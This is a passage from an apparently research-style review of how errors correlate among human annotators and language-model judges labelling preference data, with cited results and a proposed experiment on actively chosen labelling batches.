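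The human estimate is probably too low for a real labelling project. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the 100 for each question, which mixes up the annotators. The estimate therefore includes correlation from questions that are hard for everyone, but not from one person misreading the instructions or a whole session going wrong.

### Language models as annotators

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of errors across models. It uses multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions and the other with 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42% of the time on the 349-model leaderboard, where random errors would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the 71-model leaderboard, where random errors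 would give 33%.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, two models with average accuracy chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. Kim and colleagues' regression gives a figure of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

This measure does not work for preference queries. When there are only two options, two annotators who are both wrong must have chosen the same one, so the measure would always be 100%. We need to know instead whether annotators tend to be wrong on the same queries.

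In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this for AI judges on pairs of responses with reference labels. They used 400 pairs from RewardBench 2, a test set for reward models, and 300 from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons.

| Judges | Error correlation, RewardBench 2 | Majority correct | Error correlation, PKU-SafeRLHF | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
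| Five small open-weight models | 0.20 | 70.5% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 88.2% | 0.32 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 93.3% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 91.5% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average on RewardBench 2. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time, so using models from three different companies gave little protection against shared errors. The errors of the large and small models had a correlation of only 0.07 on RewardBench 2. Adding the five small models to all six large ones raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench 2 and from 67.3% to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF. On RewardBench 2, though, the three models from different companies were still more accurate than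 a majority vote of all eleven.

Kohli found a similar correlation of 0.44 among nine models on 1,000 pairs from the original RewardBench. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 95.5%. All nine models tended to favour the first response, a shared bias that swapping the options can counteract. On the sentence questions, asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

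Some of the correlation among accurate models may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer counts as wrong, so their errors appear correlated. Suppose 5% of the reference labels are wrong and each judge makes independent mistakes on 3% of pairs. The judges would appear 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.59, about the same as the strongest judges in the table.

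Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing up to 10% of them, and the correlation hardly changed. But they did this for the open-weight models, which make so many mistakes that a few wrong labels matter little. Wrong labels are a realistic concern because, as Kohli notes, language models supplied the reference labels for parts of RewardBench 2. The same concern applies to Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models share more errors. If the aim is to learn what people prefer, however, shared departures from people's answers do harm even when there is a good argument for the models' choice.

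Results from other tasks support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three language models that forecast the answers to 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Forecasting errors will always be somewhat correlated because an unexpected event surprises every forecaster.

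### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tested actively chosen batches, labelled by several people in parallel, against random or sequential queries. The ten-person study used active batches but no parallel labelling, and the datasets with many annotators were collected without active batch selection. It is therefore unknown how much of the advantage of diverse batches in simulation would remain with a group of real annotators.

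A suitable experiment would need at least four groups: random batches, top-score batches, diversified batches and sequential queries. All four should draw on the same pool of queries, so that differences in search method don't affect the comparison as they did in the simulations. Each run would use a new panel of, say, five annotators. In the sequential group, the annotators would take turns, and the experimenters would use each answer to choose the next person's query. They would record the total time as well as the number of answers.

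Experimenters could separate errors from differences in taste by giving some panels a stated goal, such as three points for the far basket and one for the near basket. They would then know the correct answers and could measure alignment when annotators make real mistakes. Other panels would follow their own preferences, as most annotators do in practice.

Every panel should also answer some randomly chosen queries, because error rates on actively chosen ones do not represent the pool. Some queries should go to the same person twice with the options swapped, and some to several people. About 400 queries, each answered by two people, would be enough to estimate a correlation near zero with a standard error of 0.05. Giving panels differently worded instructions would show how much the wording contributes to shared mistakes.

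The test answers should come from new annotators with separately written instructions. Otherwise, the same misunderstanding could affect both the training and test answers, and a reward model that had learned the mistake would score well.

The sample size depends on the number of runs, since answers within a run are not independent. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of three percentage points, an experiment would need about 36 runs per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two groups. With 100 answers per run, four groups would need 14,400 answers, which is nearly five times as many as in the ten-person study but about an eighth of the number of labels that HelpSteer3 kept.

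Researchers could answer some of the questions about correlation more cheaply with existing datasets if publishers released each annotator's labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends this, and notes that HelpSteer2 at first contained only average scores, with the individual annotations added later. To study fatigue and faulty rounds, researchers would also need to know when each person gave each answer.
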